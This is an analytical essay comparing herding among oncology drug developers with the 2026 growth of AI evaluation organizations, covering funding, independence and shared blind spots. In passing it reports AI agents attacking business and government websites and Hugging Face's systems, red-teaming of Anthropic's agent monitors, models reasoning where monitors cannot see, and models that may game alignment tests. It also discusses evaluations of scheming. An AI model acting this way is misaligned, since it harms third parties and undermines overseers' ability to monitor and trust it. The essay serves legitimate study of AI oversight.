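Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman (2026), in *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development*, counted 21 companies with 30 drugs aimed at TIGIT, a target for cancer immunotherapy. The companies had enrolled nearly 49,000 patients in 220 trials, at an estimated cost of $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion. By November 2025 regulators had approved none of the drugs, and companies had abandoned eight. Zhang and colleagues call this herding, but they apply the word whenever five or more companies pursue one target, which would include companies that chose the target independently.

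An earlier class of drugs failed in the same way. In *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023) found that 16 drugs against a growth-factor receptor went through 183 trials with more than 12,000 patients and cost over $1.6 billion, but none was approved for cancer. In half of the published animal data they analysed, the drugs had slowed tumour growth by less than 50%.

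Racing can waste more than imitation in such cases. Companies that waited for a TIGIT drug to win approval before copying it would have spent nothing, because none was approved. Companies that raced ran their trials at the same time, so they could learn little from one another's failures. In the worked example, one failed drug lowers the chance that the target is useful from 20% to 11%, which might persuade the next company to try something else. But when the target does turn out to be useful, waiting means that patients get second and third drugs years later. PD-1 attracted an even bigger crowd than TIGIT, and patients gained a great deal from it.

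### What companies do when they have more money

Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou asked whether companies make similar drugs because they lack better ideas or because they avoid risk. They needed a measure of novelty that did not depend on whether a drug later succeeded, so they compared its chemical structure with those of earlier candidates. For two molecules A and B, similarity is the number of structural features they share divided by the number found in either:

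T = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If A has 40 features, B has 50 and they share 36, then their similarity, T, is 36/54, or 0.67. A candidate's score is its similarity to the closest earlier drug that had reached human trials. Mevacor, the first approved statin (a class of cholesterol drugs), scored 0.25. Zocor, the third, scored 0.82 because it closely resembles Mevacor. More than 15% of new candidates scored above 0.8.

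Drug candidates that were one standard deviation more novel had a 24% lower chance of FDA approval. Yet the patents on more novel candidates were worth about 10% more, judging by changes in the company's share price. Companies patent drugs at the start of development, so investors would already have allowed for the risk of failure. If so, me-too projects don't pay better on average, unlike the fifth drug in the earlier example, but their returns are more predictable.

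The best evidence that companies avoid risk comes from Medicare Part D, a programme the US Congress passed in 2003 to help older people pay for medicines. It brought some companies more future income than others. For example, two companies might both sell half their drugs to the elderly and have equally long patents on average. If one holds its longest patents on drugs for the elderly and the other on drugs for the young, the first gains years of extra income, while the second soon faces cheap copies of the drugs that Medicare now covers.

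Krieger and colleagues found that companies in the first position developed more new drugs, and that the additional drugs were mostly novel. They estimated that a 10% rise in research spending was associated with 10–16% more novel candidates but at most 3% more me-too drugs. The extra candidates included drugs for children and young adults, so the companies were not pursuing only the new demand from older patients. Companies that already held large cash reserves did not respond.

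These companies evidently had novel ideas they weren't pursuing. Krieger and colleagues think most of the companies could have afforded to pursue them but feared running short of cash if several projects failed. Companies that dislike risk, like the funder who turned down a project with a 10% chance of success, can therefore fill a class with similar drugs even if none of them imitates another.

Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that chemical novelty is an imperfect guide to medical novelty. Doctors often treat Crestor and Lipitor as interchangeable, although their structures differ. The measure also doesn't suit large molecules such as the PD-1 antibodies, but the results were similar when Krieger and colleagues counted new targets instead. A patent's value to shareholders also differs from a drug's value to everyone else. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger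 and colleagues (2023) found that other researchers learn more from novel candidates than from incremental ones, which suggests that patent values understate the benefits of novelty.

### What later drugs add

Patients often gain from having several drugs in a class. A medicine that works for one person may do nothing for another or cause intolerable side effects, and doctors commonly try several in turn. About a third of the followers in DiMasi and Paquette's study received a priority rating from the FDA, which it gives to drugs that seem to improve on existing treatment. Even a late follower can be an improvement, since 16 of these 75 drugs were the fourth follower or later.

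Later drugs can also lower prices, though less reliably. DiMasi and Paquette cite an analysis of 20 drugs that entered existing classes in the late 1990s. It found that 80% cost less at launch than the most expensive drug in their class, and the average discount against that drug was 26%. *Trends in the costs of drugs launched in the UK* also found that launch prices generally fell as a class grew, though the size of the drop varied widely. But according to *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, me-too drugs often cost about as much as the original, and studies suggest that their prices fall only after the third one arrives.

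If that is right, the value of another entrant doesn't decline steadily as it did in the ten-group example. The second drug may do little to lower prices, while the fourth starts a price war. By the fortieth, patients already have a choice of drugs and insurers can already bargain, but the new drug still needs volunteers for its trials. The drug classes DiMasi and Paquette studied had a median of three approved drugs, so they are weak evidence for defending 259 projects aimed at one protein. The LifeSciVC investor, who welcomes crowding as normal market behavior, accepts that it leaves unfashionable diseases short of money and spreads experienced managers too thinly.

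Some critics would require companies to prove that a new drug improves on the best one available before regulators approve it. DiMasi and Paquette object that nobody knows at the start which company will finish first. A company could spend a decade on a drug, finish a few months after a rival and then have to meet a standard that the rival never faced. Fewer companies might then try to develop drugs in a new class, and the class could end up with none.

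### What carries over to grant-funded organizations

The timing test requires only dates, so it can apply to organizations that sell nothing, including evaluators of AI models. But regulators don't approve non-profits as they do drugs, so researchers would have to decide what counts as the leader's success. Success might be a large grant, a well-known result or a contract with an AI company, and these can come years apart. Researchers should also avoid counting imitators too soon, since non-profits that began copying last year may not have published anything yet.

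AI safety organizations can fail together too, as drugs for the same target can. If five organizations rely on the same unproven method, a donor who treats them as five independent chances will overestimate the odds that at least one succeeds. The Medicare result suggests that organizations might attempt more unusual work if they felt safer about next year's income. However, it is only an analogy because it comes from companies, and the companies with large reserves did not change their behavior.

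AI safety organizations have no close equivalent to patents. A drug company that wants to enter a protected class must find a different molecule, so its product has to differ at least somewhat from existing ones. A non-profit can usually adopt a published method unchanged, which makes copying easier and reduces the advantage of being first. That should weaken the incentive to race, though credit and relationships with funders may still reward an early start.

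Grant-funded work also seldom has a price, so it loses one of the best arguments for me-too drugs, which is that they lower prices. If three organizations already offer free reports on a subject, a fourth saves readers no money. It could still help donors by doing the work for a smaller grant, but only if donors compare costs and are willing to move their money.

Finally, the people who pay for AI safety work are often not the people who use it. Patients, doctors and insurers can refuse a drug, so a company whose drug adds nothing risks losing its investment. (Insurance weakens this check, since patients rarely pay the full price.) A non-profit can keep going for years if its donor likes its reports, even if no company or government acts on them. To find out whether the work is useful, the donor would have to ask the intended users what they would lose if the organization closed, and whether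 another organization could already give them the same thing.

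## Which model best fits the growth of AI evaluation organizations?

A common shock, in this case demand from the intended users of AI evaluation, fits the 2026 growth of evaluation organizations better than any of the other four models. By September 2026 the leaders of five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations welcomed the idea in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The common-shock model fits the beginning of the niche badly, because the first evaluators started before most of this demand existed and relied on donors to survive.

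### How many evaluators are there?

McAleese's 2025 analysis of the field listed three organizations under evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. They include METR, the digital rights advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, and Guidelight, which works on AI standards. Another member, the non-profit Transluce, builds tools for studying how AI systems behave. It founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance*. Much of the fourfold difference between the two counts comes from how they define the niche, since several of the twelve already existed in 2025 and some do little testing of their own.

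A wider definition includes many businesses. The heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, two companies that compare models, signed the Forum's letter. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a wide range of companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients.

AI companies have also started to choose evaluators themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting the kind of access an employee has, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability.

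| Evaluator | Evaluating AI models since | Known support |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022, inside another non-profit; independent since 2023 | Donations; access to Anthropic from October 2026 |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | AI Safety Fund grant in 2025; agreement with OpenAI in November 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | UK government |
| Transluce | 2024 | Donations |
| SecureBio | 2025 or earlier | AI Safety Fund grant in 2025; work with Anthropic in 2026 |
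| Accenture | 2026 or earlier | Work with Anthropic in 2026 |
| Goodfire | 2026 or earlier | Agreement with OpenAI in November 2026 |

An evaluator's founder may have chosen the niche long before its first year of work, and its first grant may predate any in the table.

The share of safety grants that goes to evaluation depends even more on definitions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven grants, worth more than $5 million in total, from a fund that AI companies and philanthropists set up in late 2023. Judging by their titles, five of the eleven (45%) pay for evaluations or benchmarks. Including two more, for automated attacks on models and for measuring the gap between safeguards and attackers, would raise the share to 64%. Neither count includes the grant to Apollo, one of the best-known evaluators, because it pays for monitors that watch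 AI agents for scheming. The fund had asked for proposals on evaluating AI agents, so its grants are a poor sample of the field.

Counting money instead of grants can change the answer completely. Stan reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood mostly does research, but OpenAI brought it in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Suppose the eleven grants were equal and totaled $5 million. Adding Redwood's grant brings the total to $41 million, of which evaluation receives 93% if Redwood is classed as an evaluator and 6% if it is classed as a research group.

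Hiring is also hard to count because employers advertise similar work as evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), preparedness or assurance, so a search for one title misses many of the jobs. People also move between companies and their evaluators. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR. That move counts as a new hire in independent evaluation, although the field as a whole gained nobody.

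### Where the demand came from

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) traces outside auditing of AI to earlier work on auditing algorithms, to researchers' interest in the risks of advanced models, and to recent laws in the European Union, California, New York and Connecticut. Each of these could lead people to found evaluation organizations without imitating one another.

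AI companies' safety policies had given evaluators possible customers before most of those laws. The policies call for stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, so someone has to test whether it can. But they didn't oblige anyone to hire outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes outside assessment as something its member companies arrange "where appropriate".

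Governments added to the demand and became evaluators themselves. According to UK AISI (2026), a network formed in 2024 brings together institutes from ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its members have since renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). NIST, the American standards agency, likewise dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium and gave it six task groups on measurement and evaluation. The institutes may have copied one another, or they may have noticed separately that fewer politicians object to measurement than to safety, which is close to Leicht's explanation for the popularity of evaluation. In guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026) predicts that businesses and governments will need these evaluators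 when deciding how to adopt AI.

Demand for AI evaluation rose fastest in 2026. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) describes how AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked business and government websites, after which the heads of leading AI companies promised independent evaluation. In September, California's governor signed two laws, one setting standards for organizations that verify AI systems and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Nearly 30 countries backed a statement calling for independent evaluations. These events would have enlarged the niche even if no founder had known that other evaluators existed.

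But demand for evaluation does not always come with money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that the need for independent assessments was growing with no suitable way to pay for them, and that philanthropy had filled part of the gap. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an opt-in industry fee to support accredited auditors, which would hardly be necessary if the laws had already created a paying market. METR says it takes no money from leading AI companies, so a company that wants more of METR's time does not pay for the staff to provide it.

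Evaluators and their donors also helped create the demand. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy organizations that campaign for governments to use evaluations. The donors may sincerely think evaluation is useful, but when such a campaign succeeds, they have helped bring about the resulting law, so it isn't an outside event that affected everyone alike. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is a plainer case. Its signatories, many of whom run evaluation organizations, urge all leading AI companies to bring in evaluators.

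The companies were also responding to one another. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access as a response to Anthropic's promise to do the same. A founder who started an evaluator because both companies wanted one would be responding to a common shock that imitation between the companies had helped produce.

Researchers could estimate how much a new law adds by comparing evaluation with a niche that shares its donors but not its law. As an invented example, suppose that founders start four testing groups and two security groups in the year before a law requires audits, and ten testing groups and three security groups in the year after. Security groups increased by half, perhaps because donors had more money. At the same rate, testing would have gained

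4 × 3/2 = 6

new groups, so the law may account for the other four. The estimate assumes that nothing else favoured testing in that year. In 2026 the hacking incidents, the companies' promises and California's laws came so close together that the method could measure only their combined effect.

### Why evaluators lasted where donors paid

Many people outside AI safety have tried to build a business on testing models. Liao (2025), in *Why eval startups fail*, writes that they appear with every new wave of generative AI, and that he had seen none succeed outside the safety niche. He gives three reasons:

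- People who can design good evaluations can earn more, and influence models more, by helping to train them. Three researchers left Epoch AI, where they had been evaluating agents, to build training tools for agents.
- Customers are scarce. A developer who understands what a 10% improvement on a mathematics test means can nearly always run the test herself.
- AI companies work to raise their scores on any test that becomes popular, in some cases by training on its questions, until the scores mean little.

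Donors solve the second problem, because an evaluator with a grant doesn't need customers. They also ease the first by supporting people who will accept a lower salary if the work makes AI safer. Donors can do little about the third problem, which safety evaluators also face.

If Liao is right, philanthropic money mattered a great deal. Commercial and safety evaluators needed similar skills and saw the same new models arrive, yet only those in the niche that donors supported seemed to last, which fits the free-entry model. But Liao relies on his own observation and gives no count of start-ups. Donor support also wasn't the only difference between the two groups, since by 2025 governments and company safety policies had given safety evaluators a role that sellers of chatbot rankings did not have. And at least two companies that sell such comparisons, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, were still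 operating in late 2026.

Leicht is more hopeful about ordinary customers. He thinks services that check for a narrow range of present risks can survive on market demand, while evaluators that look for more distant dangers need grants, government contracts or rules that use their results. The two views are compatible, since a bank may well pay someone to check that its own chatbot won't leak customers' data even if no developer will pay for a general comparison of models.

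Evaluation organizations also needed funding for their general operations. The AI Safety Fund's eleven grants averaged about $450,000, enough for a project. An organization that needs $4 million a year, as in the earlier example of a shared pool of donations, would have to win about nine such grants every year. General grants from large donors therefore have more influence on which evaluators survive. Liao's observation doesn't explain why those donors initially favored evaluation.

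### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions of each explanation for evaluation organizations, with a verdict on each.

| | Free entry | Information cascade | Reputational herding | Imitation between organizations | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry dates | Founders go where there is money: supported | Founders enter soon after a few visible choices: untested | Grants follow a respected funder's first move: untested | Founders enter once there is a success to copy: contradicted for the first entrants, untested for later ones | Founders enter in a bunch after an event: contradicted for the first entrants, supported for 2026 |
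| Private beliefs | Entry pays for us, even if the niche is full: untested | Some founders hold evidence against the niche: untested | Some funders doubt what they fund: untested | A serious organization looks like this: untested | Each founder has her own good reasons: untested |
| Funders' behaviour | They pay for good applicants, whatever these add: untested | They treat earlier grants as evidence: untested | Small funders follow large ones against their own judgement: untested | They ask for an established kind of work: supported | Many kinds of funder turn to evaluation after the same events: supported |
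| Results per organization | They fall as more groups share the work: untested | They are poor throughout if the first founders chose badly: untested | They are worst where funders had private doubts: untested | Newcomers repeat what older groups do, useful or not: untested | They hold up while demand exceeds supply: untested |
| Response to new information | Entry slows when the money does: untested | A little contrary evidence sends newcomers elsewhere: untested | Funders stay until a respected one leaves: untested | Copying goes on while the model organization is admired: untested | Activity rises and falls with the need: supported for rises, untested for falls |

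### Did newcomers wait for a success?

Applying the timing test from drug development to evaluators requires a date for the leader's success. One candidate is March 2023, when OpenAI published an account of how the team that became METR had tested GPT-4 before its release. Another is October 2026, when METR gained its new access to Anthropic.

If the success is dated to October 2026, METR, Apollo, the UK AI Security Institute, Transluce and SecureBio all started before it, and the dates for Accenture and Goodfire are too vague to tell. If it is dated to March 2023, METR started before it, Transluce started after it, and Apollo announced itself about two months after it. A founder usually needs longer than two months to find colleagues and money, so Hobbhahn had probably chosen Apollo's niche before OpenAI's account appeared. The first evaluators were therefore not copying a proven success,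 but they could have copied a decision, as a drug company can copy a rival's choice of target years before any approval. A founder in a small field would have known long before March 2023 what the team behind METR was doing.

The first entrants also came too early to have been responding to most of the common shock, because legislators had not yet written the laws and governments had not yet opened the institutes. They may have responded to an earlier shock, the rapid improvement of language models, or anticipated the later demand. People whose work is to think about future AI could plausibly have anticipated it, but that is also easy to claim afterwards.

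The evidence for 2026 is better. Accenture and Goodfire took on their roles after the companies' promises, and Lost Coast Outpost reports that a new group devoted to AI evaluation officially launched in New York that September. But a group that launched within weeks of the promises must have started preparing before them. A count in December 2026 could also err in the opposite direction, because it will miss new evaluators that have not yet published anything.

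### What founders and funders had in mind

Nobody has systematically recorded what founders believed before they chose evaluation. Their published arguments are a poor substitute, since founders have good reason to leave out their doubts. Old grant applications would be more useful because they are dated and donors hold the rejected ones as well as the successful ones. An applicant who cited existing evaluators as proof that testing matters was treating earlier choices as evidence, as founders in a cascade do, while one who cited a new law was responding to a shock. Applicants still write to please donors, so a researcher would want to interview some founders too.

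Funders' behaviour is easier to observe but can be misleading. The AI Safety Fund had at least eight backers: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. They pooled their money and one administrator ran the reviews, so the eleven grants reflect something closer to a single judgement than to independent agreement among the backers about evaluation. The fund named the subjects it wanted in advance and received more than 100 proposals. Researchers who wrote evaluation proposals because the fund had asked for them were under a mild form of what DiMaggio and Powell called coercive pressure.

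AI companies' choice of evaluators is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR, which has tested leading models for longer than almost anyone. That is a good reason to hire it. By Scharfstein and Stein's argument, an executive would also look much worse for missing a danger after hiring an unknown evaluator than after hiring METR. To separate the two motives, a company could have its staff rank several evaluators' work without knowing who did it. If they still ranked METR first, they would be responding to its work rather than its reputation.

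Demand for evaluations doesn't necessarily produce new organizations, because established ones may meet it. If METR doubles its staff, the amount of evaluation grows but the number of organizations stays the same. That could be better or worse than adding a new organization, depending on whether it would have looked for something METR overlooks.

### What counts as a good result?

Under free entry, each additional evaluator should achieve less than the last, but testing this would require a measure of what evaluators achieve, and publicity is a bad one. Leicht argues that a model that deceives its users in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that does so in half of them. He also thinks that AI companies like results that make their models look alarmingly capable, and can promote such results through the access they grant and what they publish. An evaluator who wants attention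 will therefore spend too much effort on showing what models can do and too little on measuring how often they do it.

The AI Safety Fund's grants fit this description. All five projects in the narrow count concern what AI can do, or help people do, in biology, hacking or other technical work. Judging by their titles, none measures how often a model misbehaves when nobody has asked it to. But the fund had requested proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity, so the funders' priorities could explain the pattern even if nobody was seeking headlines. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, made the related complaint to Curi that evaluations tend to look only at performance and often don't measure how much a model's answers vary. His firm sells evaluations, so he benefits if people think the existing ones are inadequate.

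If Leicht is right, some niches within evaluation are crowded and others are neglected. A new group may add little by becoming the ninth to test whether models can hack, but it would add a lot by being the first to measure some rare but harmful behavior.

A better measure would record what people did with the results, such as delaying a release or fixing a safeguard. When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to pass an evaluation before release, and evaluators seldom said whether a company should release a model, so even an excellent test could have had no visible effect. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that people still question the state of the science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

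Evaluators' response to bad news is just as uncertain. Liao and Leicht both published criticisms that a founder with doubts could have read, and evaluation kept growing. In a cascade, such criticism might have been enough to send newcomers elsewhere. But in 2026 the hacking incidents and the companies' promises gave founders much stronger news in favour of evaluation, which would have hidden any move away from it.

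The common shock model does best in the table partly because evidence for it is easy to find. Legislators and companies date and publish their laws, promises and contracts, while a founder who suppresses her doubts leaves no record. Nineteen of the 25 predictions are untested, including all those from the cascade and reputational herding models.

### Was interpretability a cascade that broke?

Interpretability offers a test that evaluation has not yet had, because it has received bad news. Hendrycks attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities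 update*, from trying to fully explain neural networks to research that could help safety work within about 18 months.

A cascade and ordinary learning would produce different reversals. In the earlier example of founders whose research is right 70% of the time, everyone in a cascade shares a public confidence of 84% in testing, and a single contrary study lowers it to 70%. Now take a research team whose own work has given it five more favourable findings than unfavourable ones, each of the same reliability. Its odds are

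(7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1,

which is a confidence of 98.6%. One contrary result lowers that only to 96.7%, and the team would need five to be back at even odds. People in a cascade should therefore turn on slight evidence, and experienced teams only on a lot of it.

DeepMind and Anthropic had two of the most experienced teams, and each said its change of direction took about a year. The DeepMind team had earlier published negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a model's activity into understandable parts. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into ordinary text was going better. Both teams were learning from their own results, which a cascade would have prevented.

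Lindsey's other reasons concern what Anthropic now needs more than whether the old approach worked. Models have begun to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading that reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, such as attacks on outside computer systems, and wants to know what the model was thinking at the time. These reasons could lead a team to change direction even if its old research had been going well, so they are closer to a common shock than to learning about the old agenda. They also resemble the events that increased demand for evaluators.

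Anthropic's team may also have been influenced by DeepMind's, which announced its change of direction first. The models and incidents that Lindsey cites came after DeepMind's announcement, so that announcement cannot have been the only reason. But the team could have decided first and found these reasons afterward, and only its internal plans from early 2026 would show which came first.

None of this rules out a cascade among junior researchers. A student who took up interpretability because Anthropic's leaders favoured it may never have had much evidence of her own. If so, we would expect her to have changed direction soon after the leading teams did, even if her own project was going well. She might then be in a new cascade towards practical work, with no more evidence than before. SPAR still listed about 18 interpretability projects a few months after DeepMind's announcement. This doesn't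 settle whether there was a cascade, because DeepMind argued for a different kind of interpretability rather than for leaving the field, and the list doesn't show which kind the mentors had in mind.

A field can also learn late, after putting a lot of work into an approach. In his exchange with Braun about ambitious research, Shlegeris wrote that mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad" for AI safety because of what the people in it could have done instead. He wished they had become pragmatic sooner or described their progress towards ambitious goals more carefully. This is a claim of crowding in the strict sense, and it could be true even if nobody herded. To support it, someone would have to estimate what those researchers would have achieved elsewhere and subtract the value of learning that the ambitious approach was so hard.

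Some interpretability researchers are now moving into evaluation. OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor alongside METR and Apollo, and Anthropic's interpretability team helps investigate the company's own incidents. If more groups do the same, evaluation will gain entrants that already have staff and donors, and a list of newly founded organizations will not include them.

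## When is it useful to have many organizations in one niche?

Several evaluators may be better than one because surprising results need repeating, different methods catch different faults, no single evaluator should be indispensable, and evaluators must exist before anyone urgently needs them. Repeating results and varying methods help only if the evaluators make different mistakes. How much a newcomer adds depends on what the existing evaluators miss. For example, interpretability groups that become evaluators crowd the niche further, but they can also examine a model's internals where others see only its answers.

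### What a second and third evaluator add

Suppose a model has a dangerous trait, such as a tendency to sabotage its users' work, and each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing it. If three evaluators' mistakes are fully independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%.

If the three share every blind spot, the other two miss whatever the first misses, and the chance is still 30%.

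Real evaluators are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the method they all use cannot detect 15% of dangerous traits, and each evaluator independently misses a share q of the rest. To keep each evaluator's overall miss rate at 30%, 0.15 + 0.85q must equal 0.3, which makes q about 0.18. The chance that n evaluators all miss the trait is then

0.15 + 0.85qⁿ.

| Who tests the model | Chance that everyone misses the trait |
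|---|---|
| One evaluator | 30% |
| Three that share every blind spot | 30% |
| Three that share half their blind spots | 15.5% |
| Ten that share half their blind spots | 15.0% |
| Two that share half, and one with an unrelated method | 5.3% |
| Three that are fully independent | 2.7% |

Going from three evaluators to ten with the same method gains half a percentage point, while replacing one of the three with a group that works differently gains ten points. Herding is therefore especially harmful among evaluators, because if new ones copy the methods of an admired one, they also copy its blind spots, and the field loses most of the benefit of having several.

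More evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, three independent evaluators will together flag 27%. A company could wait until two of the three agree, which would cut false alarms to about 3%, but it would then miss the dangerous trait 22% of the time.

It is better to treat the first alarm as a reason for another evaluator to test the model. Suppose one model in ten has the trait. After one alarm, the chance that the model has it is 44%, and after a second, independent alarm it is 84%. If the second evaluator reruns the first one's test and reproduces its mistakes, the chance stays at 44%.

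Other groups also need enough detail to replicate the results. UK AISI recommends that reports include this much, but evaluators don't always provide it. For example, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and published an appendix on its methods, but left out its prompts and code, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026).

### Where evaluators share a blind spot

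Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, which lets their software send a model questions and receive its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that this reveals little about how a company monitors and restrains the AI agents it uses internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. If so, having more groups test finished models would not have helped catch it.

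Evaluators found other faults once they worked inside the companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The four assessors OpenAI chose in November have different jobs. METR is looking for misbehaviour in a large training run, and Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of alignment, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside the models. They should share fewer mistakes than four groups running the same test.

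But all four assessors depend on what OpenAI lets them see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of them could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. A fifth assessor on the same terms would face the same limits, so giving the first four wider access might be more useful.

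Variety matters more when nobody knows which method is best. Cotra, of METR, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks outside groups should put less effort into checking companies' claims, which are mostly too vague to verify, and more into finding new kinds of evidence. UK AISI also considers the science too young for an evaluator to certify that a model is safe.

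If they are right, donors would be unwise to fund only one approach, even the most promising one. This is a stronger argument for funding several methods than for funding several organizations, since METR could set up competing teams of its own. But those teams would share managers and probably many assumptions.

### Can evaluators share results too quickly?

A community can lose a good method even if everyone reports honestly. Zollman (2007) showed this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, using a model from two economists. In the model, scientists choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each uses the one she thinks more promising, sees how well it works, hears the results of the colleagues she is in touch with, and chooses again. If a good method has unlucky early results and everyone hears about them, they may all drop it, and then nobody produces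 the evidence that would have changed their minds. This can happen even though the scientists see one another's actual results, which founders in an information cascade do not.

As a simplified example, suppose five groups know that an established test for deception works half the time. A new test works 60% of the time, but they don't know this. If one group tries the new test on ten cases, there is a 17% chance that it will work on fewer than five. If the other groups hear about that result immediately, all five may abandon the test. If each group instead tries it on ten cases before they compare results, there is only about a 6% chance that it will work on fewer than 25 of the 50. But if the new test is actually worse than the established one, waiting to compare results means the other four groups will have wasted 40 trials on it.

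Zollman's simulations showed a similar trade-off. In some circumstances, a community whose members knew less about one another's results was more reliable but took longer to reach a conclusion. In a 2010 paper, he called the useful middle course *transient diversity*, in which people pursue different methods long enough to test them properly, but not forever. Limiting what people hear about one another's results can achieve this, as can starting them off with very firm opinions. Doing both makes people too slow to change their minds, and the community does worse than with either alone.

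Later work narrowed the finding. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) varied the assumptions and found that restricting communication helped mainly when learning was hard, for example when there were few researchers, their experiments were small and the two methods were almost equally good. Real communities can seldom tell whether they face these conditions. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) used a different model and similarly found that diversity helped only when problems were difficult enough.

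The case for temporary diversity has held up better than the case for limiting communication. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help groups solve problems, including people's reluctance to change their habits, work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

AI evaluation may be one of the hard cases, because it has few groups, noisy results and no agreed measure of success. Evaluators should still share their findings with one another, because a company can fix a dangerous fault only after somebody reports it. According to Cotra, companies also learn about one another's safety practices mainly from what they publish. Evaluators could publish immediately and still commit to different methods for a fixed time. A donor could help by promising to fund an unusual approach for two years,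 whatever its first results.

### When a spare evaluator is worth its cost

METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If no other organization could do this work, governments would have to accept METR's priorities and timetable, and outsiders would struggle to tell when it was wrong. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Expanding METR would fix the staff shortage but make everyone depend even more on one organization.

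Evaluation organizations also take time to build, so one that seems unnecessary one year may be badly needed the next. Stein-Perlman (May 2024) observed in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. A donor could reasonably have concluded that the field had enough evaluators. After the Hugging Face incident in 2026, METR and Redwood Research were able to send people to OpenAI for six days, but they were short of staff and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

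A Tech Policy Press article describes how, after a steam boiler exploded in nineteenth-century Germany, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect boilers. That association became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect cars and medical devices. The article urges people to set up similar institutions for AI before a disaster forces them to.

This argument justifies only a limited amount of spare capacity. Suppose keeping an evaluator in reserve costs $4 million a year. If each year there is a 20% chance of an incident in which the evaluator would prevent $50 million of harm, it is worth $10 million a year. A second reserve evaluator helps only if two such incidents happen at once. If the chance of that is 4% a year, the second evaluator is worth $2 million a year, half its cost.

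### How independent are evaluators?

An evaluator can be independent of the company it tests, so that it has no reason to please that company. It can also be independent of other evaluators, so that they don't all make the same mistakes. An organization that takes no money from AI companies can still have the same blind spots as the rest of the field.

In November 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum are much more closely tied to AI companies, and to one another, than they appear. He described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help start evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, a METR board member who had been its chief operating officer was also a founding adviser at Transluce. The head of Guidelight had worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy,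 a donor to AI safety. Bak-Coleman allowed a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

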